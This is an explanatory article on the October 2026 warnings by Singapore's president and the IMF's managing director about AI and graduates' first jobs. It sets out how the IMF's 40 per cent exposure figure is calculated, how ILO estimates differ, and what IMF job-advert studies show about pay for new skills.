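# The October 2026 warnings by Singapore's president and the IMF about AI and graduates' first jobs

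## What was said in Bangkok on 12 October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, told an audience in Bangkok that artificial intelligence (AI) is already reducing demand for new graduates. Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said on the same stage that AI will in time affect about 40 per cent of the world's jobs. The two remarks are about different things, although *Get ready for an AI jobs tsunami* (2026), in the trade magazine for personnel managers Human Resources Director, combined them in a single sentence under its headline. Tharman was describing a change that he believes has already reached people looking for their first job. Georgieva's figure is a long-run estimate for workers of every age and includes the jobs that AI will make better.

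A first job, or entry-level job, is one open to people with little or no work experience, here usually new graduates. These workers have traditionally drafted routine documents, checked figures, written simple code and answered standard queries while learning their trade. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do many of the same tasks. An employer who uses software for these tasks may see no reason to hire beginners, who then have nowhere to gain experience.

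### The panel and its subject

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank finances development in poorer countries. Their 2026 annual meetings, which brought together finance ministers and central bank governors, ran from 12 to 18 October. The panel, titled "Small AI: More and Better Jobs", took place on the opening day and included Tharman, Georgieva and Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank Group. Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, also spoke at the forum, as Poosuwan reported in *'เอกนิติ' ชูแนวคิด AI in All-All in AI-AI for All* (2026).

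The World Bank's announcement, *Small AI, Big Jobs* (2026), was about developing countries, not graduates. It defined small AI as "practical, affordable applications designed for local languages, infrastructure, and budgets". Banga argued for it with examples. A nurse at an Indonesian clinic who cannot identify a patient's rash could photograph it and send the picture to a doctor who also covers twenty other clinics. *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* (Tham, 2026) reports that the World Bank is working with Google on a platform in India through which a farmer who cannot read could point a phone at a diseased plant and buy the right insecticide. Banga expects such tools to help create work in five fields: infrastructure, farming, primary healthcare, tourism and manufacturing. He wants jobs that serve local needs, and less reliance on work that rich countries send abroad.

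Banga told the panel that some 1.2 billion young people will turn 18 over the next fifteen years. Four days later he compared that number with a projection of only 420 million new jobs, though Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) gave the period as a decade. He argued that for countries facing this shortfall, AI that arrives too slowly may be a greater danger than AI that takes jobs away. China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026) reported that argument, along with World Bank figures showing that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that low-income countries account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use.

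As Singapore's president, Tharman is a largely ceremonial head of state, so his remarks on the panel were not necessarily government policy. Voters elect the president, who has a say over the national reserves and senior public appointments, but the prime minister and cabinet govern and set labour policy. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke about AI the same day at a bank's conference in Singapore. He wanted "a better society enabled by AI", Devaraj (2026) wrote in *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*, and he asked employers to keep mentoring junior staff. AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026) reported his view that retraining workers is the harder but more sustainable path.

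Tharman was on stage because he also co-chairs the World Bank's High-Level Advisory Council on Jobs, which the bank announced in August 2024. At a public event that October, Banga thanked him and Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, for giving the council their time, according to the Istana's *Transcript Of President Tharman Shanmugaratnam’s Fireside Chat* (2024). Banga told the Bangkok audience that the phrase "small AI" came out of a meeting of the council, according to chiraprapa's *“Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026).

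### Tharman's argument

Tharman's worry about graduates is part of a larger worry that countries can no longer count on economic growth to produce good jobs. "This is not a one-off shock. This is a whole new era," he said, according to Tham's report. He pointed to China and India, which are growing well but creating few good jobs, and he expects AI to widen the gap between growth and job creation if governments stay passive. He also warned of a K-shaped economy, in which some workers pull ahead while automation displaces the broad middle.

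The urgent part of the president's warning concerns the "first rung in employment", which he said is "now seeing less demand". He added, "The evidence is already very clear, it's clearest in the most AI-exposed sectors" (Reuters, *Singapore’s President warns of AI’s risk to employment for fresh graduates*, 2026).

Exposure measures how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, not whether the job will disappear or improve. An accountant and a data-entry clerk may both have highly exposed jobs, but the same software could make the accountant faster and the clerk unnecessary. The most exposed sectors Tharman had in mind were "the tech companies themselves", according to the fuller quotation in AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026), but he thought the pattern was becoming clear "across the board in the US and elsewhere". He said that American demand for graduates had fallen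 for the first time in a century and that the wage premium, the extra pay graduates earn over people without a degree, had also shrunk significantly. AsiaOne's account includes no figure from him for either decline and no supporting study.

Tharman argued that a delayed start matters because a cohort that waits a year for work then competes with the next cohort for the same openings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people graduate every year and employers offer 8,000 first jobs each year. In the first year, 80 per cent find one. The 2,000 who miss out join the next 10,000, so 12,000 people compete for 8,000 jobs and the success rate drops to 67 per cent. A year later it is 57 per cent, although employers still offer as many jobs as before. The example overstates the effect because it assumes that everyone keeps looking and nobody settles for other work, but the direction is right.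 People who are waiting also lose skills and, in Tharman's words, "trust in the future".

Tharman said that the support governments gave young jobseekers during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic may have to become permanent. A temporary subsidy can be enough after a recession, because hiring recovers and the queue of jobseekers clears. If demand for beginners has dropped for good, the queue will not clear by itself. He wants "the public sector incentivising the private sector to take in fresh graduates". In AsiaOne's report, he did not specify what the incentive would be, how large it would be or who would pay for it.

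He also wants universities to change. Tham quoted him as calling them "overwhelmingly academically focused". He would put more internships into degree courses or adopt more of the dual model, in which students spend long periods in a firm as part of their education. He declined to choose between specialised and broad study. He said that some fields need depth and others need exposure to several disciplines, and that planners should have the humility to admit they cannot tell what the future will require.

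Earlier in the session, Tharman had offered a more hopeful idea, the one-person company, which a single founder runs with AI tools and which may take on a few employees later. AI gives these founders cheaper access to markets and know-how than small firms had before. His example was the Chinese province of Zhejiang, where a service alliance gives one-person companies shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. He sees this as a new form of job creation and thinks governments should encourage it. The idea doesn't fully answer the first-job problem, because a one-person company hires nobody at the start and a founder straight out of university lacks the experience that a first job would have provided.

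His last concern was a "new divergence" between developing and advanced economies. RYT9's *IMF&World Bank* (2026), a Thai agency report of the session, recorded that his hope for the next five years was to avoid that gap. This brought him back to the panel's official subject, since small AI is meant for countries that cannot afford large AI.

### Where the Singapore figures came from

Several reports of the panel include statistics about Singapore that the journalists supplied. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, quoted Tharman on the first rung and then immediately gave the share of Singapore's 2025 university graduates in full-time work, 74.4 per cent. Human Resources Director did much the same, remarking that Singapore's own figures "show the pressure". In his reported remarks, the president spoke about the world and cited data from the United States,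 not Singapore, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that he had cited the Singapore figures as his evidence.

In a January 2026 interview at Davos, reported in The Straits Times article *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations* (2026), the president said that Singapore would meet the AI challenge earlier than most countries because it is small and open and competes on technology. In Bangkok, however, he did not present Singapore's graduates as proof of a global trend, and a bad year for them neither confirms nor refutes what he said there. His claim that the evidence is "already very clear" depends mainly on records from the United States and other countries where AI is widely used.

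### Why a fall in hiring does not settle the cause

In the sentences that Reuters and AsiaOne quoted, Tharman said that demand was down and pointed to where the drop was clearest, but he did not say outright that AI caused it. Both outlets took him to mean that AI was responsible, which seems a fair reading given that he was speaking on a panel about AI and jobs. Still, a fall in hiring is far from enough to show that AI caused it.

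Almost any slowdown hits newcomers hardest, so their being hit first is weak evidence that AI is the cause. A firm with 100 staff might lose ten people each year and replace them with ten graduates. If it decides it needs only 95 staff, it can hire five graduates instead of ten and dismiss nobody. Its workforce then shrinks by 5 per cent, but its graduate hiring falls by half. The result is the same whether the firm bought a chatbot, lost a customer or faced a higher interest bill.

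Employers in 2026 had other reasons for caution. The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent, down from 3.5 per cent in 2025, assuming oil prices would rise by nearly 41 per cent, according to AP's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The share of graduates who find work will also fall if universities produce more of them and employers hire only as many as before.

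A firm may leave a post empty because AI software now does the work, because managers expect it soon will, or because the money for the salary has gone into computing. A company that is hiring less because of weak sales may also prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason.

To sort these out, economists look for a comparison group of similar workers or firms that AI has affected less, which suggests what would have happened without it. If AI is the cause, hiring of beginners should have fallen further in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, starting around the time the tools came into use. It should also have fallen further than hiring of experienced people in the same firms. Researchers often count vacancies, the posts employers are trying to fill, and these usually change in number before total employment does.

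Tharman's remark about the most exposed sectors is a rough comparison of this kind. But AI's effect is hard to isolate in technology, the sector he named. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and many cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before generative AI was in common use at work. A drop in their graduate intake could come from AI, from the end of that hiring boom, or from both.

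Banga was the most cautious of the three on this point. According to chiraprapa's Thai report, he acknowledged the fear that large language models will destroy jobs and called it "possible, but not yet provable". China Daily reported that he also urged governments to collect better data and pay for labour-market research, above all in low-income countries, where the effects are only beginning to show. His institution was promoting a small AI programme, so he had reason to play down the threat. Even so, his position on what can be proved is easier to defend than Tharman's.

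### Georgieva's 40 per cent

Georgieva called the effect of AI on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless". She put the impact on jobs "over time" at around 40 per cent worldwide, "jobs either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", and added that some of this was already visible. AP quoted her words in full. The 40 per cent includes workers whom AI helps to do the same job better, perhaps for more pay, as well as workers who lose their jobs, and Georgieva did not say how large each group would be. Economists use the word "complementarity" for how likely AI is to help workers in an exposed occupation instead of replacing them.

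Georgieva had used both the figure and the image before. The 40 per cent estimate dates from IMF staff research in January 2024. That May in Zurich, she compared AI to a tsunami and said it would probably affect 40 per cent of jobs "in the next two years", Reuters reported in *Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a "tsunami"* (2024). In Bangkok, after those two years had passed, she called the tsunami slow-moving and gave no deadline. She had also made the point about beginners before. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 she said the tasks AI eliminates are usually those that make up entry-level jobs.

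On young people, she and Tharman broadly agree. In Fore's report, she said new entrants are the people to worry about "first and foremost", because they would normally start in routine work and rise from there. If that work is gone, they may be left with work in a coffee shop, which she did not think any young person wants "as their professional future". Human Resources Director, citing Bloomberg, reported that she saw AI hollowing out routine work while creating lower-paid jobs in sectors such as construction, and that she called this "not a story to celebrate".

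Yet in the same session she told the audience to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people". She said AI is shifting demand for now, but immediately added, "That may not be the case in the future." *World bank-IMF ชู ‘จ้างงาน’ วาระโลก* (Bangkokbiznews, 2026) reports that she described more demand for highly skilled work and low-paid services, and less for the routine jobs in between. This need not contradict Tharman, because total demand for workers can hold steady while demand for new graduates falls, if the new openings are for experienced specialists and building workers. But her remarks do rule out a popular reading of the two warnings, that the IMF sees jobs in general already disappearing.

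Georgieva's other concern was tax. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) summarised it as a risk that AI tilts the economy from labour towards capital. Many governments raise much of their money from income tax on wages, social contributions and taxes on what wage earners spend. If a company replaces employees with software, some of the money it spent on wages becomes profit, which governments often tax more lightly and companies can more easily shift abroad. Revenue then drops just as more people need help. China Daily quoted her as asking for "sustainable revenue models that account for reduced labor participation and rising capital concentration". RYT9 reported that she was also thinking of older people, who would depend on public support if AI took over their work.

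She returned to the subject twice that week, more calmly. On 16 October she told another panel that the net impact on jobs is positive, though "services don't pay a lot" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared this with the opening of world trade, which brought an overall gain while many millions of people lost their livelihoods.

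Georgieva (2026) had written the day before, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". That is hard to reconcile with her remark on Monday that some of the impact was already visible, and it is far from Tharman's "already very clear". New graduates are a small part of any workforce, so the statements could be consistent if the damage is real but too concentrated to show in national totals. Her blog post also describes the 40 per cent as jobs "exposed to AI". This is a weaker claim than the one made on stage, that AI would augment, downgrade or eliminate those jobs, because an exposed job may not change much.

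## How the IMF arrives at 40 per cent of jobs

Georgieva's 40 per cent comes from *Gen-AI*, a paper that Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and six colleagues wrote for the IMF in January 2024. *Gen-AI* estimated that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. The paper belongs to a series that IMF staff publish to encourage debate, with a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the IMF's.

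Officials and journalists have since repeated the number without the method. Digital Watch's *IMF chief sounds alarm at Davos 2026 over AI* (2026) gave both percentages in its account of Georgieva's remarks that January. By the day of the Bangkok panel, news outlets were presenting the estimate of overlap between AI and human work as a prediction. RTP's *IA poderá transformar 40% dos empregos a nível global* (2026) told Portuguese readers that day that AI should affect about 40 per cent of jobs, and Human Resources Director wrote that 40 per cent "will be affected".

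The 2024 paper still appears to be the source of the figure, although Fore's article on the panel links it to the October 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, the Fund's twice-yearly survey of the world economy. The contents of that edition list no chapter, box or chart on AI and employment. Its three chapters cover the global outlook, cost-of-living crises and corporate tax. Two charts have AI in their titles, one about trade and the other about how countries' readiness for AI compares with their energy mix.

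According to a bangkokbiznews headline from the same day, *IMF ชี้ AI ทำให้ความต้องการจ้างงานลด 10%* (2026), the IMF also says AI is lowering demand for labour by 10 per cent. Unlike the 40 per cent figure, this one is about hiring, and neither can be worked out from the other.

### Scoring an occupation's exposure

The calculation starts with an index that three American academics, Felten, Raj and Seamans, published in 2021. Their 2023 paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, sets out the formula again. They began with ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and playing strategy games. They then took 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of more than 800 occupations.

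To connect the two lists, they asked people how closely each application relates to each ability. Khan (2024) explains in *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* that the respondents were gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The index is therefore based on how closely members of the public thought AI was related to abilities such as oral comprehension, rather than on measurements of AI doing the jobs.

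With *x* as the relatedness score, *i* as the application and *j* as the ability, the exposure of an ability is the sum of its ten scores:

$$A_{ij} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

(The *i* on the left-hand side has no further role once the ten scores have been added.) Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition, and the other eight scores go on top. The exposure of occupation *k* is then a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

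$$AIOE_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} w_{jk} A_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} w_{jk}}, \qquad w_{jk} = L_{jk} \times I_{jk}$$

AIOE stands for AI occupational exposure. The weight *w* is *L* times *I*, where *L* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is. Both values come from O*NET.

Suppose work required only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2. In a clerk's job, comprehension has a combined weight of 20 and steadiness a weight of 4. The clerk's score is (6 × 20 + 2 × 4) ÷ 24, or 5.3. For a bricklayer the weights are reversed, so the score is 2.7.

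Felten and colleagues deliberately chose the neutral word "exposure". Telemarketing gets the same score whether software suggests replies to a human seller or a bot makes the call.

Felten and colleagues tested whether the 2021 index, which counts video games among its ten applications, was out of date. They set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero and recalculated the scores. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, so the overall ranking hardly changed, although telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top. More seriously, the index covers only "narrow" AI, meaning software that finds patterns and makes predictions. It leaves out systems that act on their own, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2021.

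### Scoring complementarity

Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, because AI can read and summarise documents. Most people would let AI file their forms but would not accept a verdict from it. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second score to capture this difference. Its five authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper, with three others.

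They went back to O*NET, which rates occupations on 57 "work contexts", and picked the 11 that seemed to them most relevant to whether a society would let AI work unsupervised. To these they added the occupation's "job zone", a rating from 1 to 5 for the education, training and experience it requires. They sorted the twelve items into six components:

- communication (face-to-face discussion, public speaking)
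- responsibility (for results, for other people's health)
- physical conditions (outdoor work, closeness to others)
- criticality (consequences of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions)
- routine (how little of the job is already automated, how unstructured it is)
- skills (the job zone)

Each item is on a scale that runs up to 100. The researchers calculated the complementarity score, θ, by averaging the items within each component, averaging the six components and dividing by 100. The lowest score is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58.

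Pizzinelli and colleagues then used θ to mark down the exposure of occupations that AI is more likely to help:

$$C\text{-}AIOE_i = AIOE_i \times \left(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{MIN})\right)$$

Here *i* is the occupation and θ_MIN is the lowest complementarity score of all. Hand cutters keep their full exposure, while a surgeon's falls by 47 per cent. (The annex to the 2024 paper prints this formula with a bracket out of place, so the 2023 version is the one to use.)

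The researchers acknowledge that they chose the 11 contexts by their own judgement. They checked the result by dropping one component at a time and concluded that none had excessive influence. They also expect the protection that θ describes to weaken as people come to trust AI with diagnoses or driving, so they offered a version of the formula that multiplies (θ − θ_MIN) by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 counts today's reservations in full, while 0 leaves only raw exposure.

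### From scores to a percentage

Both scores are relative. A clerk is more exposed than a bricklayer, but no point on the scale marks where "exposed" begins, so Cazzaniga and colleagues drew the line at the median. An occupation above the median of AIOE counts as highly exposed, and one above the median of θ counts as highly complementary. They divided the high-exposure occupations into high and low complementarity, but kept the low-exposure occupations as a single group because AI has few uses in those jobs.

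The researchers then counted workers using a database from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, which records how many people each country employs in each of 72 broad occupational groups. They added up the workers in the highly exposed groups to get a percentage for each country, then combined the countries' percentages, weighting each by working-age population.

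An invented economy with five occupations and 100 workers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The exposure scores here run from 0 to 1.

| Occupation | Exposure | θ | Workers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm worker | 0.10 | 0.50 | 25 | Low exposure |
| Builder | 0.25 | 0.60 | 15 | Low exposure |
| Shop assistant | 0.55 | 0.45 | 20 | Low exposure |
| Manager | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18 | High exposure, high complementarity |
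| Clerk | 0.90 | 0.40 | 22 | High exposure, low complementarity |

The median exposure is 0.55, the shop assistant's score, so only managers and clerks are above it. They make up 40 of the 100 workers, so the headline is "40 per cent of jobs exposed to AI". The median of θ is 0.50. The 18 managers are above it and the 22 clerks are below, so AI is more likely to help the managers and to replace the clerks' tasks.

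Changing the exposure cut-off changes the headline figure, even though the technology and everybody's job stay the same. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.50 adds shop assistants to the exposed group and raises the headline to 60 per cent. Because shop assistants also have low complementarity, the number of workers in the risky group nearly doubles, from 22 to 42. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 instead leaves only the clerks, and the headline falls to 22 per cent.

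A real economy has hundreds of occupations, so a small shift in the line would change the result less than it does here. But some occupations are still borderline. Pizzinelli and colleagues placed surgeons in the low-exposure half, whereas the 2024 paper gives them as an example of a job with high exposure and high complementarity.

The example also shows that better AI would not raise the figure. If every exposure score doubled, the median would double too, and managers and clerks would still be the only occupations above it. The percentage can change only if occupations swap places in the ranking, workers move between occupations or researchers change the cutoff.

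Complementarity, meanwhile, has no effect on the 40 per cent. It only divides the exposed jobs after the researchers have counted them.

In 2023, Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the exposure index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, and that trying to produce one would not be prudent yet. Three months later, the same five people and three colleagues published a paper whose summary put "almost 40 percent" in bold type. Its text repeats the caveat that the measures are relative, but a percentage of all the world's jobs sounds absolute when quoted in a speech. More exactly, about 40 per cent of workers are in the half of occupations whose abilities overlap most with AI.

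### What the method finds

The results for the three groups of countries, with Khan's for Singapore, are as follows. All figures are percentages of employment.

| | Highly exposed | High complementarity | Low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Emerging markets | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| Singapore, residents only | 77 | 38.9 | 38.6 |

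The world figure is close to the emerging-market figure because most people of working age live in emerging markets. Rich countries are more exposed because more of their people work in offices. In Britain, where professionals and managers make up a large share of the workforce, almost 70 per cent of workers are highly exposed. In India, where many people farm, the share is 26 per cent.

Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that in advanced economies about half of the exposed jobs may suffer and the rest could benefit. The precise shares are 55 and 45 per cent respectively, and a roughly even split is unsurprising because the dividing line is a median. The balance is worse in other economies, and in low-income countries AI is likely to help fewer than a third of exposed jobs.

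The numbers for poorer countries are also the least reliable. O*NET describes American jobs, and the IMF method assumes that a clerk in Malawi does the same tasks as a clerk in Ohio. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) instead accounts for the tasks people do in each country. By that measure, exposure in low-income countries is about 0.8 US standard deviations lower than in rich ones, largely because people with the same job title do different work.

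Later IMF studies apply the same two measures to Asia. Cucio and Hennig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, found that about a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (IMF, 2025) put exposure at about half of all jobs in the advanced economies of Asia and the Pacific and about a quarter in the region's emerging and developing economies. Both shares are lower than those for the corresponding groups worldwide, although the second comparison is inexact because the region's emerging and developing group includes low-income countries, unlike the IMF's worldwide emerging-market group.

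### Singapore, by the same method

Khan's paper, which the IMF published in August 2024 as background for its regular review of Singapore's economy, puts the country's exposed share at 77 per cent, the top of the range for advanced economies. The share in the others starts at about 46 per cent. Few Singapore residents are farm workers, labourers or machine operators, and low-exposure jobs account for only 23 per cent of residents' employment. Khan used the 2022 labour force survey and counted only residents, which leaves out foreign workers on temporary permits. Many of them work in construction and other manual jobs, so including them would probably lower the 77 per cent.

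The split between high- and low-complementarity occupations matters more for graduates than the total does. Khan's high-complementarity group consists mainly of managers, teachers, and people in engineering, science, health and law. The low-complementarity group includes clerical staff and some sales workers, but also professionals in business, administration and information technology, fields that many graduates enter. If the index is right, a nursing graduate and a computing graduate face quite different prospects, even though both are entering highly exposed occupations.

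Women are more at risk than men by this measure. About 49 per cent of employed women are in exposed jobs with low complementarity, compared with 29 per cent of men, largely because more women do clerical and business support work.

Khan also found that half of workers aged 15 to 24 were in exposed jobs with low complementarity, while only a fifth were in exposed jobs with high complementarity. This tells us little about the graduates in Tharman's warning, because the age group makes up about 6 per cent of the workforce and, as Khan notes, typically consists of students in casual or part-time jobs rather than graduates seeking permanent ones. Khan adds that early experiments in writing, coding and call centres showed that generative AI can help inexperienced workers, which would reduce some of the risk.

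### The ILO's lower estimate

The ILO estimates that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. This is much lower than the IMF's 40 per cent, but the two organisations do not contradict each other, because they count different things.

The ILO considers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and it starts from tasks instead of abilities. Pizzinelli and colleagues describe how the 2023 version of this method worked. Researchers scored every task in an occupation by how easily AI could automate it, then looked at the average and spread of those scores. A high average with little spread meant that AI could do most of the job, while a low average with a wide spread meant that it could take over some tasks and leave a person to do the rest. The more recent ILO estimates sort occupations into bands, from no exposure to the highest.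 Unlike a cutoff at the median, this kind of method does not automatically class half of all occupations as exposed.

The choice of definition makes a large difference to the estimate for Singapore. The ILO's estimates for 2025, reported by the trade website Human Resources Online, put 42.2 per cent of the country's employment in occupations with more than minimal exposure. Khan's figure is 77 per cent. The surveys and years may differ, but the gap of 35 percentage points has more to do with the definition than with changes in Singapore's workforce.

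The bands also distinguish workers who could hand an occasional email to AI from those who could hand over nearly everything, which a single percentage, whether 23 or 40, does not. Across the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, 22.9 per cent of workers are in exposed occupations, but only 3.3 per cent are in the most exposed band. About 67 per cent have no identified exposure.

The two bodies of research do disagree about poorer countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), a background paper by the ILO and the World Bank, finds that developing economies face less automation than advanced ones but have comparable potential for AI to assist with tasks. The IMF finds that potential far smaller in low-income countries, at 8 per cent of jobs against 27 per cent in advanced economies. The ILO says the joint study covers 135 countries and about two-thirds of global employment, and warns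 that disruption may reach developing countries before productivity gains do.

### Why the figure is not a forecast

The 40 per cent is the share of workers in exposed occupations, so it can be correct without anyone losing a job, and later job losses would not make it more accurate. The share could even fall as jobs disappear. If half the clerks in the invented economy lost their posts and found no others, 29 of the remaining 89 workers would be in exposed jobs, and the figure would drop from 40 to 33 per cent.

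The low-complementarity share is closer to a measure of risk, but it isn't a forecast of job losses either. Cazzaniga and colleagues kept the size of each industry and the tasks in each job fixed, and did not account for new kinds of work, trade between countries or the possibility that cheaper services attract more customers. High complementarity does not guarantee safety, since a lawyer who cannot use AI software may lose out to one who can. According to a 2026 IMF note on an AI workshop, the effect on employment depends on both how many jobs automation removes and how it changes the tasks and expertise that a job requires.

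The 40 per cent figure has no date attached. Cazzaniga and colleagues considered their results more relevant to the short and medium term than to the distant future, but wrote that it is difficult to foresee how quickly firms will adopt AI. Their estimate did not include the two-year horizon that Georgieva mentioned in Zurich in May 2024.

The paper does include a model of how AI might change incomes. In its scenarios, the researchers assume that the share of national income going to the owners of capital rises by 5.5 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2014. Because this rise is an assumption, it does not independently support Georgieva's worry that AI will shift income from labour to capital.

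### First jobs

The method is least informative about graduates starting their first jobs, the people Tharman was discussing. The researchers gave each occupation one exposure score and one complementarity score, and assumed that AI affects everyone in an occupation in the same way. The method therefore treats a trainee accountant and a partner with thirty years' experience as equally exposed.

The complementarity score (θ) probably makes beginners look safer than they are, because everyone in an occupation gets the same score. It is higher for occupations with more responsibility, more freedom to make decisions and more serious consequences for mistakes. That describes a senior lawyer's work, but a new lawyer may spend the first year summarising documents for somebody else.

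Exposure also distinguishes poorly between graduates, because around 90 per cent of workers with degrees were in highly exposed occupations in most of the six countries that Pizzinelli and colleagues studied in detail. They found no simple relationship between exposure and age. The youngest workers tended to be less exposed than those in mid-career, but the young workers who were exposed were less likely to have jobs that AI would complement.

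When Cazzaniga and colleagues discussed age, they worried mostly about older workers. They suggested that younger people might be better placed to take advantage of AI because they are adaptable and familiar with new technology, while older people could struggle to find new work. Georgieva may well be right to worry most about new entrants, and much has happened since January 2024, but she needs evidence other than the research behind her 40 per cent figure.

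The scores are more useful for sorting workers into more and less exposed groups so that economists can compare what later happens to each, as researchers have done with American payroll records. According to a footnote on earlier automation in the 2024 paper, routine jobs in the United States shrank mainly because fewer people moved into them from unemployment or from outside the workforce, which suggests that automation hurt jobseekers more than people already in work. If AI follows the same course, the first sign will be a change in whom firms hire, which a count of existing jobs cannot show.

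## What the IMF found in job advertisements

Job advertisements record hiring more directly than exposure scores do. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed many millions of advertisements for the IMF in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, published on 14 January in the same series of staff papers as the 2024 estimate. Georgieva (2026) presented the results the same day in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*. Much of what she said about jobs when she spoke in Bangkok nine months later appears to rest on the paper.

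### What counts as a new skill

The adverts come from Lightcast, a company that collects them from more than 220,000 websites, removes duplicates and records the skills each employer asks for. The study covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark, Brazil and South Africa. American records go back to 2010, but the Danish, Brazilian and South African ones start in 2021. Online adverts over-represent professional jobs. This is a serious problem for studying Brazil's labour market as a whole, but less of one for studying the jobs graduates apply for.

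Lightcast's list has more than 30,000 skills. For each one, the researchers took all the American adverts that mentioned it between 2010 and 2024, and called the skill new if less than 1 per cent of them dated from 2010 or 2011. If 50,000 adverts ask for a certain program, for example, it is new if fewer than 500 of them appeared in the first two years. (The researchers also corrected for the growing number of adverts.)

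A "new" skill is therefore one that was rare in 2010, whether or not it involves AI. Power BI, a program that turns data into charts, counts as new, but Python, the programming language behind much AI work, does not. Germany's ten fastest-growing new skills in 2024 included generative AI, QR codes and industrial dishwashers.

About one in ten job adverts in advanced economies and about one in twenty in emerging markets list at least one new skill. Information technology accounts for more than half of the new skills. AI skills, which include using tools such as ChatGPT and building models, appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of American adverts before 2015 and in almost 5 per cent by the first half of 2025. Some coverage of the Bangkok panel confused new skills with AI skills. In Ukraine, InternetUA's *ШІ-бум може призвести до ліквідації або переформатування 40% робочих місць у світі* (2026)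 reported that 10 per cent of American jobs already required AI skills, about twice the share in the adverts.

Jaumotte and colleagues also projected demand for new skills in 54 countries by assuming that each occupation needs them as often as it does in America. Singapore came second, behind Luxembourg. The projection uses no Singaporean adverts, and it is weak evidence about graduates' chances, since an employer can ask for more skills while hiring fewer people.

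### What the skills pay

The researchers compared the pay offered in 54.3 million American and 5.6 million British job adverts from 2020 to 2024. They compared each advert only with others for the same occupation in the same industry, county and year, and adjusted for the number of skills listed. Without these controls, the result might only reflect higher pay in London than in Leeds, or the longer lists of skills in adverts for demanding jobs.

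Job adverts that asked for a new skill offered 3 to 3.4 per cent more pay, or roughly £900 to £1,000 on a salary of £30,000. Those that asked for four or more new skills offered 15.1 per cent more in the UK and 8.5 per cent more in the US.

British employers offered 7.5 to 8 per cent more pay for AI skills, whether the job involved building AI or using it. American employers offered over 8 per cent more for people who can build AI but only about 2 per cent more for people who can use it, slightly less than the 2.5 per cent they offered for new skills unrelated to AI.

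These premiums do not measure what a graduate would gain by taking a course. The researchers did not compare adverts from the same employer. They also found that, among listed American companies, those with growing demand for new skills tend to be larger, more productive and less financially constrained. Such companies may pay more for any post. The adverts also cover every level of experience.

### How the researchers compared regions

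To find out what happens to a whole local economy, Jaumotte and colleagues divided the United States into commuting zones, areas based on where people travel to work, and compared 2013 with 2023. A simple comparison would mislead, because a local boom may lead firms both to hire more people and to ask for new skills.

The researchers therefore predicted each zone's demand from facts that the later boom could not have influenced. They took the zone's mix of occupations in 2000 and looked at how often adverts for those occupations in California and the UK already asked for new skills in 2013. The Californian part of the prediction for zone *c* is

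$$Z_c = \sum_o \frac{E_{c,o}}{E_c} \times s_o$$

where *E* with both subscripts is the zone's employment in occupation *o*, *E* with one is its total employment, and *s* is the share of Californian adverts for that occupation that asked for a new skill. The British part has the same form. Suppose 10 per cent of a zone's workers were programmers and the rest were drivers, and that 20 per cent of Californian adverts for programmers and 1 per cent of those for drivers asked for new skills. The zone's predicted demand is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 per cent.

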